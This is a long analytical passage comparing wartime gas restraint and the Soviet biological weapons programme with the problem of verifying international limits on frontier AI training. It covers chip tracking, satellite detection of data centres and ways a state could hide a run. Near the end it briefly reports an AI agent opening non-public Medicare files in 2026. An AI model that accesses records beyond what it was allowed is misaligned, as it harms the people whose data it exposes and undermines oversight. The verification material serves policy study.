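Between the wars governments adopted a simpler rule that covered all gas, which left no room to argue that gas released from cylinders was exempt. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a ban on any first use of gas. A subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised him to treat gas like other weapons and to forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The Washington treaty never took effect, but Price and Tannenwald trace the Geneva Protocol of 1925 directly to its clause on gas. When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first.

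Fear of retaliation is the most obvious reason the pledges held. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, reports that gas was always a consideration in Western strategy, but that the West would have used it only if the enemy did. In 1942 Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill promised him that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

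Price and Tannenwald think fear of retaliation is an incomplete explanation, because states have also held back when nobody could reply in kind. They cite the Korean War, the French war in Algeria and, above all, the American war against Japan, in which gas would have been highly effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. The Japanese example is weaker than they suggest, because Japan had gas, and in 1942 the British army feared that Japan might use it in India. Their better objection is that states had just as much reason to fear retaliation for submarine attacks on merchant ships and for the bombing of cities, yet the limits on both collapsed.

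Lack of preparation explains part of the difference. Legro writes that when the war began, Germany did not have many of its latest agents in deliverable form. Early victories with conventional weapons and growing shortages of raw materials then gave it reasons to put gas aside. As late as May 1943, German production of most types was less than half of what the general staff wanted. But an army can choose to prepare, so the lack of preparation also needs explaining. Price and Tannenwald attribute much of it to legal and moral opposition, which kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon.

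Legro puts more weight on what armies believed about how to fight. His earlier article, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994), compares how Britain and Germany reacted to accidents and apparent breaches. In August 1940 twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day, although he had good reason to suspect an accident. The Royal Air Force had believed in strategic bombing since the First World War and had been pressing for a wider campaign. Neither side's commanders were as committed to gas. British officers disliked the civilian chemists and special companies that came with it, and the air force did not want gas to displace high explosive. German doctrine depended on fast movement, which gas slowed.

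Both sides therefore explained away incidents that could have started a gas war. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo in 1939 and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the episode as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided that there was too little objective evidence. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian harbour of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies covered it up. When a German shell released gas from an Allied depot at Anzio, the Allied commander immediately told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German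 believed him.

Legro examined seven such reactions across submarine warfare, bombing and gas. By his own scoring, military culture predicts all seven outcomes, and none of three rival theories predicts more than three. He chose the cases and judged the cultures himself, which biases the score toward his theory. Fear of retaliation also explains the gas incidents quite well, since a side that fears a gas war has good reason to overlook a single shell. Halder seems to have been afraid of starting one. Legro's stronger evidence comes from 1944, when India was no longer in danger but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used gas.

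Whatever the motive, this forgiveness mattered, as it did in Axelrod's rerun tournament, because an enemy that retaliated for every suspected gas shell would have started a gas war several times.

Price and Tannenwald themselves attribute the restraint to a taboo. They point out that gas is unusually easy to defend against, yet it came to inspire more dread than weapons that killed far more people. Part of that dread was an unintended result of lobbying. After 1918 the chemical industry and the gas warfare services exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and budgets, and opponents of gas then used the same frightening scenarios to argue for a ban. Because of the taboo, using gas became a decision for political leaders, not just artillery officers.

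Soldiers do not seem to have shared the taboo to the same degree. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii, in which up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan. Only 24 per cent favoured using it first, while 67 per cent took the reciprocal position of supporting it only as retaliation. Japan had already used gas, however.

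ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, argues that modern armies avoid gas because it does not work well with the way they fight, so they lose little by not using it. Price and Tannenwald argue that military establishments never settled whether gas was useful and often rated it highly. After British trials in December 1939, for example, officers called it "a potential weapon of great value".

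These explanations conflict less than their proponents imply, because they affect different parts of the same bargain. Retaliation lowers what a cheater can expect afterwards, while poor preparation, a hostile military culture and a taboo all reduce the temptation T. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, lowering T from 5 to 3.5 lengthens the longest lag at which restraint is still the better choice from six rounds to 15. A modest threat was therefore enough to deter an army that had little desire to use gas. On this evidence, the threat of retaliation was probably necessary between Germany and its enemies, but it would have been a weaker safeguard against a weapon that generals were eager to use.

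### A secret lead in nerve agents

Germany also had nerve agents that could have changed this calculation. It produced tabun during the war and had also developed sarin. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), a blog's extract from a press article, reports that the Allies knew nothing of either. It also quotes a US Army textbook's judgement that attacks with them might have altered the outcome of the war.

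The best account of what Hitler believed comes from the testimony Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, gave at his own trial. According to the record of the Nuremberg Military Tribunal, he attended a conference at Hitler's headquarters on 15 May 1943, where Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Ambros said that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany could. Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly in tabun. Ambros said tabun was probably known abroad, since scientists had published on it in 1902 and sarin appeared in patents. He added that other countries could soon copy both agents and make them in much larger quantities. Supporters of gas warfare raised the idea again in August 1944, and Ambros says that he and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, blocked it.

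As a defendant, Ambros had an obvious interest in this story. A passage of the trial record at the Mazal Library credits him with helping to dissuade Hitler, and History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports a chemistry professor's claim that Ambros exaggerated what the Allies could do. But Ambros also testified that people around Hitler wanted to use gas and Hitler himself did not. If so, the warning reinforced a decision Hitler had already made. Hot Air quotes Raymond Zilinskas, a weapons specialist, calling Hitler's restraint "a real mystery".

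Even so, the episode shows that a compliant side can do little about a capability it does not know exists. The Allies could not prepare protection against tabun or threaten a matching reply, so their safety depended on what Germany believed about them. Tabun did not deter the Allies either, because they did not know Germany had it. Restraint survived partly because Germany doubted that it was ahead. Had Hitler known the truth, he would still have faced mustard gas and heavy bombing, so the mistake may not have been decisive.

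The same mistake could do harm in a race to develop a technology. A government may hesitate to use its own weapon if it wrongly thinks its rival has a secret one. If it wrongly thinks its rival is secretly training a more powerful AI system, however, it has a reason to train one too. This is an inference, and it depends on development itself being the forbidden act in the AI case.

### Victims who could not answer

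The gas treaties have a good record, and most of the exceptions Morrow notes in the IILJ draft were attacks on countries that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China from 1937, and Iraq used it against Iran.

The Chinese knew about gas attacks as soon as they happened, and by 1942 the British had reports that left little doubt about them. According to Legro, the British army preferred to ignore the reports because retaliation might bring gas warfare to India. The War Office had reacted similarly in late 1940 to reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. When the British commander in the Middle East proposed threatening retaliation, the War Office refused and ordered that nobody publicise any Italian use of gas. It feared that an empty threat would show Germany that Britain was afraid of gas.

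Churchill's promise to Stalin upset the British chiefs of staff, partly because they had no means of checking a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. A victim that relies on an ally or on world opinion, rather than on its own ability to retaliate, first has to convince others that it was attacked.

Iran alleged that Iraq had used gas within two months of the start of the war in September 1980, but outside experts first documented the attacks in March 1984. The soldiers under attack knew almost at once, while everyone else waited more than three years for confirmation. Iraq denied the attacks in the meantime and, according to BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme that features Price, refused to admit its use of gas even as abundant evidence emerged.

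The date also matters for Morrow's data. He counted Iraq among the late violators and described it as losing ground when it began using gas. If Iran's first allegation was true, Iraq began while still advancing, and the case looks more like an early breach by a side that did not fear retaliation.

The gas attacks continued after they were confirmed. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of the war, when it claimed a right to defend its territory. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told his critics that they lived "on a civilized continent" and that views on the matter differed. Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), a post on an international relations blog, calls the world's reaction at the time tepid and part of a pattern of industrial states quietly tolerating gas outside their own wars. It adds that states later responded by agreeing the Chemical Weapons Convention,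 which bans possession as well as use. The treaty came too late to help Iran during the war.

Price and Tannenwald explain these cases by the distinction that governments drew between civilised and uncivilised enemies. Italy said openly that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. But the countries regarded as uncivilised also lacked gas, so this explanation is hard to separate from fear of retaliation. The German war against the Soviet Union helps a little to separate them. Nazi leaders despised the Soviet population and let millions of Soviet prisoners die, but they did not start a gas war against an army that could have responded in kind. That fits fear of retaliation better than it fits the distinction between civilised and uncivilised enemies. Legro's account of German doctrine is also consistent with this restraint.

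### Which conditions gas met

| Condition | Ypres, 1915 | Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | Japan in China, Iraq against Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick observation | Yes | Yes for use, no for nerve agents | Yes for the victim, but outsiders were slow or silent |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes, until the last months | Yes |
| Limited gain from one breach | Yes | Yes with older gases, doubtful with nerve agents | Not clearly, since the attacker could repeat the breach |
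| Recognisable line | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to retaliate | Only after five months | Yes | Little or none |

The clearest difference between the cases where restraint failed and the one where it held is the ability to retaliate. In 1915 the Allies had no gas ready to release, whereas in 1939 both sides had stocks and had said they would use them in retaliation. A clear prohibition did not protect China or Iran, and restraint failed at Ypres even though the gain was small and everyone saw the breach. Germany was guessing how useful gas would be, so a rival in AI development may also break a limit because it overestimates the gain.

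Repeated dealings mattered less than the theory predicts. By the spring of 1945 the Nazi leadership had no future dealings to protect, and the Allies feared a desperate gas attack. But the German military grew more careful. It gave chemical stocks top priority for scarce transport so that no accident could give the Allies a pretext, and after a spill in April it proposed telling them where the depots were, which Hitler vetoed. Legro also notes a historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers may have held back partly because they, unlike Hitler, expected to live under the victors.

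Quick observation of violations is the condition most likely to mislead anyone who generalises from gas. Violations were quickly observed because the rule covered use, which the victim could hardly miss. The Geneva Protocol left governments free to develop and stockpile chemical weapons, so Germany's nerve agents would have broken it only if used, and the Allies learned nothing about them from watching the battlefield.

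## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a secret breach of a development ban

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, so the victims would notice any breach. A ban on development covers the work that comes before an attack. A government can break it in its own laboratories for years without harming anyone abroad, so its rivals learn of the breach only from inspectors, spies, defectors or accidents.

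A limit on development also slows retaliation in kind. Britain and Germany already had stocks of gas in 1939, but a government that obeys a ban on stocks has to rebuild its programme before it can retaliate with the same weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created these conditions, and the Soviet Union, one of the two governments that settled its final text, broke it from the start.

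### What the Convention forbids

The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Each party undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, do not justify. Unlike the Hague declaration on gas, the Convention does not depend on reciprocity, so a party that has not formally withdrawn must comply even if a rival cheats.

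The test of type and quantity makes a breach hard to recognise. A laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing the same strain in the same equipment for a bomb is unlawful. To tell the difference, an outsider would have to know how much the laboratory made and why.

Britain had proposed the treaty. The arms-control scholar Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions from the final text, which mainly imposed a duty to consult and gave nobody the right to enter a laboratory. Under Article V, a party can ask for clarification of a concern, and review conferences between 1980 and 1991 worked out procedures for expert meetings (The Trench, *Treaties are like roses*, 2022). A party could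 also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal for a ban, then changed its position in 1971. At the end of that year, Leitenberg writes, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the offensive programme begun in 1928, so Soviet leaders had decided to break the ban before they signed it.

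Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines but reported to the Defence Ministry. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a top-secret edict of 1971, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives 1973 as its founding year. Biopreparat and three ministries together ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make agents in wartime, and together they could produce thousands of tons within a year of the order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

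Historians know only part of why the Soviet government breached the ban, because the decision papers remain secret. Zilinskas, who interviewed former staff with Leitenberg, assigns much of the responsibility to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind while the state suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov apparently judged that leaders would pay to catch up only if he offered them a weapon. He found an ally in Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, who was facing officers who thought nuclear weapons had made his programme pointless.

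Distrust of the United States helped their case. KGB officers told scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons in secret. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion after Nixon's announcement by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a covert programme continued, until other officials found out and stopped the operation in mid-1971. Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision, but he relies on interviews, since the Central Committee papers he obtained begin in 1986. Either way, the United States had no good means of proving that it had stopped developing biological weapons.

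### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains American intelligence files that show how slowly the news spread. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt ran a vague report in October. That month the CIA found insufficient evidence to blame an illegal weapons store. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring only after fuller reports appeared early in 1980. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

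By March 1980 most American agencies saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but seeing no adequate evidence of current production. By October 1981 the committee called an active programme only "possible".

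The United States had meanwhile asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. According to the State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident*, the Soviet Foreign Ministry answered on 20 March 1980 that the outbreak had natural causes and had nothing to do with the Convention. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city.

The meat story was plausible enough to divide scientists. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reviewed the evidence for the CIA and came to doubt its sources. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of spreading toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. Other scientists pointed out that spores could have escaped from defensive research, which the Convention allows.

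Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough for defensive work, but American weapons specialists thought the release was pounds. The Convention's test depends partly on quantity, so evidence from the outbreak alone could not settle whether the site had broken the treaty, even 15 years later with autopsy and wind records available.

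Voluntary disclosure did not help either. After the 1986 review conference, the parties began to exchange data on certain laboratories. The State Department (1988) noted in a cable that the Soviet list of October 1987 included Sverdlovsk as a centre for biological defence.

### What the defectors revealed

The first detailed account from inside the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. The journalist Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, and Leitenberg both give that date, but Zilinskas puts the defection in March. If the October date is right, the Convention had been in force for more than 14 years when he defected.

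President Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta five weeks later and did not raise the matter. In January 1990, according to Hoffman's Kremlin papers, the Foreign Ministry proposed giving the West a little more information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that any exchange would contradict earlier denials, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart. Shevardnadze's talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

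Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior Western officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme, without success. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and became leader of an independent Russia, told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. In April he issued a decree promising to keep to the Convention. His government said the offensive programme had run until March 1992, which meant the breach had lasted 17 years from the Convention's entry into force and nearly 20 from its signature. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, left for the United States the same year. His account showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme.

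The breach may have continued. In September 1992 the United States and Britain said that the work was still going on, and Russia agreed to open its military biological sites. Its negotiators then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Western aid helped to convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work and gave outsiders access to them, but three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again denied that an offensive programme had ever existed. The State Department found in April 2021 that Russia still maintained an offensive programme (quoted in National Defense University Press, 2023).

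### Why the United States did not retaliate in kind

The American government protested, publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaching the ban and later paid to convert former Soviet weapons facilities to civilian use, but it did not restart its own programme. Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive biological weapons programme between 1971 and 1992.

Nixon had given up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. According to Zilinskas, the United States closed its programme because the weapons "lacked military usefulness". Retaliating in kind would have meant building a weapon it did not want, and its nuclear forces were already a more credible threat. In Morrow's terms, only one side gained from the breach, and reciprocity cannot protect a rule in that case.

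The repeated game gives the same result. In the earlier example, mutual restraint is worth 3 a round, mutual cheating is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a round is a year and detection takes 14 years, cheating is better when it yields more than about 3.6 a round. This assumes that the victim abandons restraint once it discovers the cheating. If the victim will keep to restraint regardless, the cheater goes on collecting the higher payoff however short the detection lag is. Soviet officials who believed their own intelligence had no more reason for restraint, because they thought the Americans were already cheating.

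The United States could bear this because the breach did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Soviet sprayers and bomblets depended on aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and the stocks of 1990 still held ordinary strains, not engineered ones. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* repeats Alibek's more alarming claim that Sverdlovsk made tons of anthrax a year for ballistic missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. Europe and China were within range, however, and Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared. The weapons were never used in war, so their military value remains a matter of judgement.

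Secrecy also limited what the Soviet Union could do with its biological weapons. Zilinskas notes that hiding the programme preserved the chance of surprise but gave up any deterrent effect, as Germany had done with tabun. The weapons would have been useful only in a major war. That kept open the West's response window, meaning the time a compliant side has to act on a secret breach before the breach gives the violator a lasting advantage. A secretly trained AI system might give its owner an advantage much sooner, if the owner could use it in peacetime to speed up research or break into a rival's computers without revealing the system. None of these historians discusses AI, so the comparison is an inference.

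### Would inspections have been enough?

The episode can be read as a lesson about one badly designed treaty. Zilinskas writes that the Convention's weaknesses on verification, investigation and penalties became widely understood only after the programme came to light. Complaints about verification continue. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published in 2026, argues that without verification the Convention is becoming a forum for political accusations, including Russia's claim in May of that year that Germany runs a military biological programme in Ukraine. In an official statement on Embassy Life, Russia blames the United States for blocking a verification protocol since 2001.

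This reading is largely right about detection. Inspectors with a right of entry would probably have noticed something wrong at 40 to 50 sites, and the Soviet leadership might never have approved the expansion if it had expected inspections. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the decision.

The case for inspections is weaker on what happens after detection. From late 1989 the British and American governments had an insider's account, and the programme continued for more than two years while they protested. Soviet officials kept denying the programme after the 1991 visits, and the access that Russia promised in 1992 failed at the military laboratories, where it mattered most. Inspections would have told the United States about the breach years earlier, but its government would still have needed a response that Soviet leaders feared.

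## A hidden training run: what a rival could see, and when

The Soviet programme Biopreparat hid weapons work among vaccine plants, but a government secretly training a frontier AI model would have more physical evidence to hide. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the chips need a building, a power supply and cooling. Outsiders can also measure compute (the chips and the calculations they perform) more easily than scientific skill. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, adds that only a few companies have enough compute for frontier work.

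*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a test case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and to let monitors watch it. Neither side has to stop, but each is warned of what the other is building. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks this agreement would be weaker than a cap but easier to reach.

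Suppose a state signs such an agreement and then carries out a large training run without declaring it. It would need the chips for the run, and it could either build a secret site for them or use a declared data centre and lie about what the chips there are doing.

### The chips

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that new chips are relatively easy to track because production depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

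Existing chips are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI has identified data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

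Some advocates of an agreement are more optimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. But the remaining 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and a single site of 100,000 would be enough for a very large run.

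Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, and they usually appear after the chips have moved. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent estimates put the Chinese total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The article still considers that figure very unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten, because of smuggling and because Chinese firms also use chips abroad by remote access.

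An agreement could improve on export controls because both governments would open their records, but a government that planned to cheat would be helping the smugglers. A rival could notice a shortfall in the chip inventory before the cheating government had built anything, though it would not learn from the shortfall where the chips were or what they were for.

### The site

Satellite images are the best means of finding a new data centre without the host's consent. According to Epoch AI, data centres come online in stages over months or years, and images show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and finish the work. Cooling equipment, backup generators and substations distinguish an AI data centre from other large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used such images to check sites in the United Arab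 Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and found that activity on the ground at both did not match what the companies had announced. A rival could therefore have warning of a forbidden run at a large new site before it began, which victims of gas attacks could not count on.

How much a rival could see depends on the size of the site. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need for two sizes of run if its chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

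| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible sign | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None: it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 292 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too big for the building | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a larger scale | 3 days | 292 days |

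A site of 10,000 chips can be identified by its cooling plant rather than its size. The chips would fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his test it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

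On these figures, a high limit is easier to monitor than a low one. A run of 10^27 operations would take eight years at the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, so a cheat who wanted to finish sooner would have to build a larger, more visible site. If the limit is 10^25, a site of 1,000 chips that looks like a hotel from above could finish a run of that size in under ten months.

Electricity records add only limited evidence of a hidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips draws a steady 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the American government has identified 137 such mines. The records would have to come from the utilities, and a state that was cheating could alter or withhold them.

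None of this accounts for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed site big enough for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds such a site technically feasible but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Satellites would probably track the construction well. Once the site was under water, its heat would help find it only in very shallow or calm water, and the repair work might be the clearest sign.

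### A declared data centre with a false account

A state could train the model in a data centre that it had already declared and claim that the chips were serving customers. Satellites would not reveal the run, because there would be no new building to detect. Monitors would have to establish what the chips had been doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND based partly on 18 expert interviews, sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of them technical. Built-in security features could make each chip record its own activity and sign the record so that nobody could alter it (attestation). Network taps vetted by both sides could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters could estimate a site's total computation.

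The sensors matter because the operator could falsify a data centre's own logs. The declared jobs would have to add up to the total computation implied by the meters. Monitors could also re-run a sample of the declared jobs on trusted chips to check the results. A secret run would then show up either as computation missing from the declared jobs or as a declared job that monitors couldn't reproduce. How soon they found it would depend on how often they checked.

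These tools are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the stronger mechanisms need at least two years of development. It describes limiting the speed of the connections between chips as a promising option, which could let operators serve users but not train large models. Existing technology could probably do this, though the approach has many drawbacks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a review from the Oxford Martin School, is slightly more optimistic and concludes that verifying AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Its scheme needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have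 verified.

Until then, monitors could insist that chips stay off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires continuous on-site checks of declared clusters. Where the checks cannot give enough assurance, operators must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Verifying that a chip is idle is much easier than working out what a busy one is doing, but the host country would lose any lawful work the chips had been running.

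### People

Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, all of which depend on people. They are the most readily available because they need no new technology, but how well they would work is uncertain and depends on how many people know about the secret run and how loyal they are. A large site would have many builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but Biopreparat ran for years before a defector exposed it.

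Inspections would be most useful when someone already had a suspicion. Several proposals include challenge inspections, which let one side demand access to a particular site at short notice. The notice would have to be short because a million chips working together could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days. A state that argued for a month over the terms of a visit could finish the run before the inspectors arrived. Russia drew out talks on access to its military biological sites for years.

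Few estimates of a covert project's overall chance of success have been published. The AI Futures Project has written a scenario, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. In it, a covert project wins only if it both stays hidden and progresses fast enough, and the group puts the chance of that below 10 per cent. The figure is the group's untested judgement about one scenario. A reader of the group's blog objected that slowing America down could be worthwhile for China even if the covert project failed. This is a good objection, because a small chance of winning deters only a government that has something to lose by trying. The amount of monitoring needed for deterrence also depends on how fast a cheat could catch up, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tries to calculate.

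### What a limit on compute misses

All these methods look for computation on a large scale, and developers can gain capability in other ways.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If they cut the requirement for some dangerous capability tenfold, from 10^27 operations to 10^26, a site of 10,000 chips could do the work in 292 days instead of eight years. The run could then fall below the limit, and the state might break no rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds limits on the research itself hard to enforce, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace and AI research needs relatively few chips. It suggests that intelligence agencies look for likely researchers and follow hiring and chip rentals. It argues that secret research of this kind would be harder to detect than the weapons programmes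 that agencies have searched for.

A state could also spread one run over many small sites. In distributed training, each group of chips works on a different part of the data and the groups exchange their results over the internet. The draft treaty written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this left a loophole the draft did not adequately close. An evader could keep thousands of groups just below the threshold, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

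MIRI's remedy is to count memory as well as speed, so that a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory must also register. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret run and force the evader to use five times as many sites, for a total in the tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each one, and MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems plausible for a network that large, but the cost and site estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. The sites would also be too small for satellites to pick out, so detection would depend on the chip inventory and on people talking.

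Daley points out that developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more computation for each answer, as recent reasoning models do. A limit on training runs would not cover this. An agreement could extend to inference, the use of a finished model, but monitors would then have to watch far more lawful business.

The same gap affects models that a company trains lawfully and keeps for its own use. A rival would learn from the declaration how much compute went into the model, but not how capable it was or whether the company was using it to speed up further research. Baker and colleagues' framework includes checks on a model's test results, but an agreement that only required states to declare training runs would not require those checks.

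Monitoring compute would also not reveal what an AI system does once it is running. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The incident breached no agreement between rivals, because none covered it, but it is an example of a government waiting about three months to learn what a foreign company's AI had done to its records. The delay may include both time when nobody had noticed and time when the company knew but had not yet reported it.

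### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

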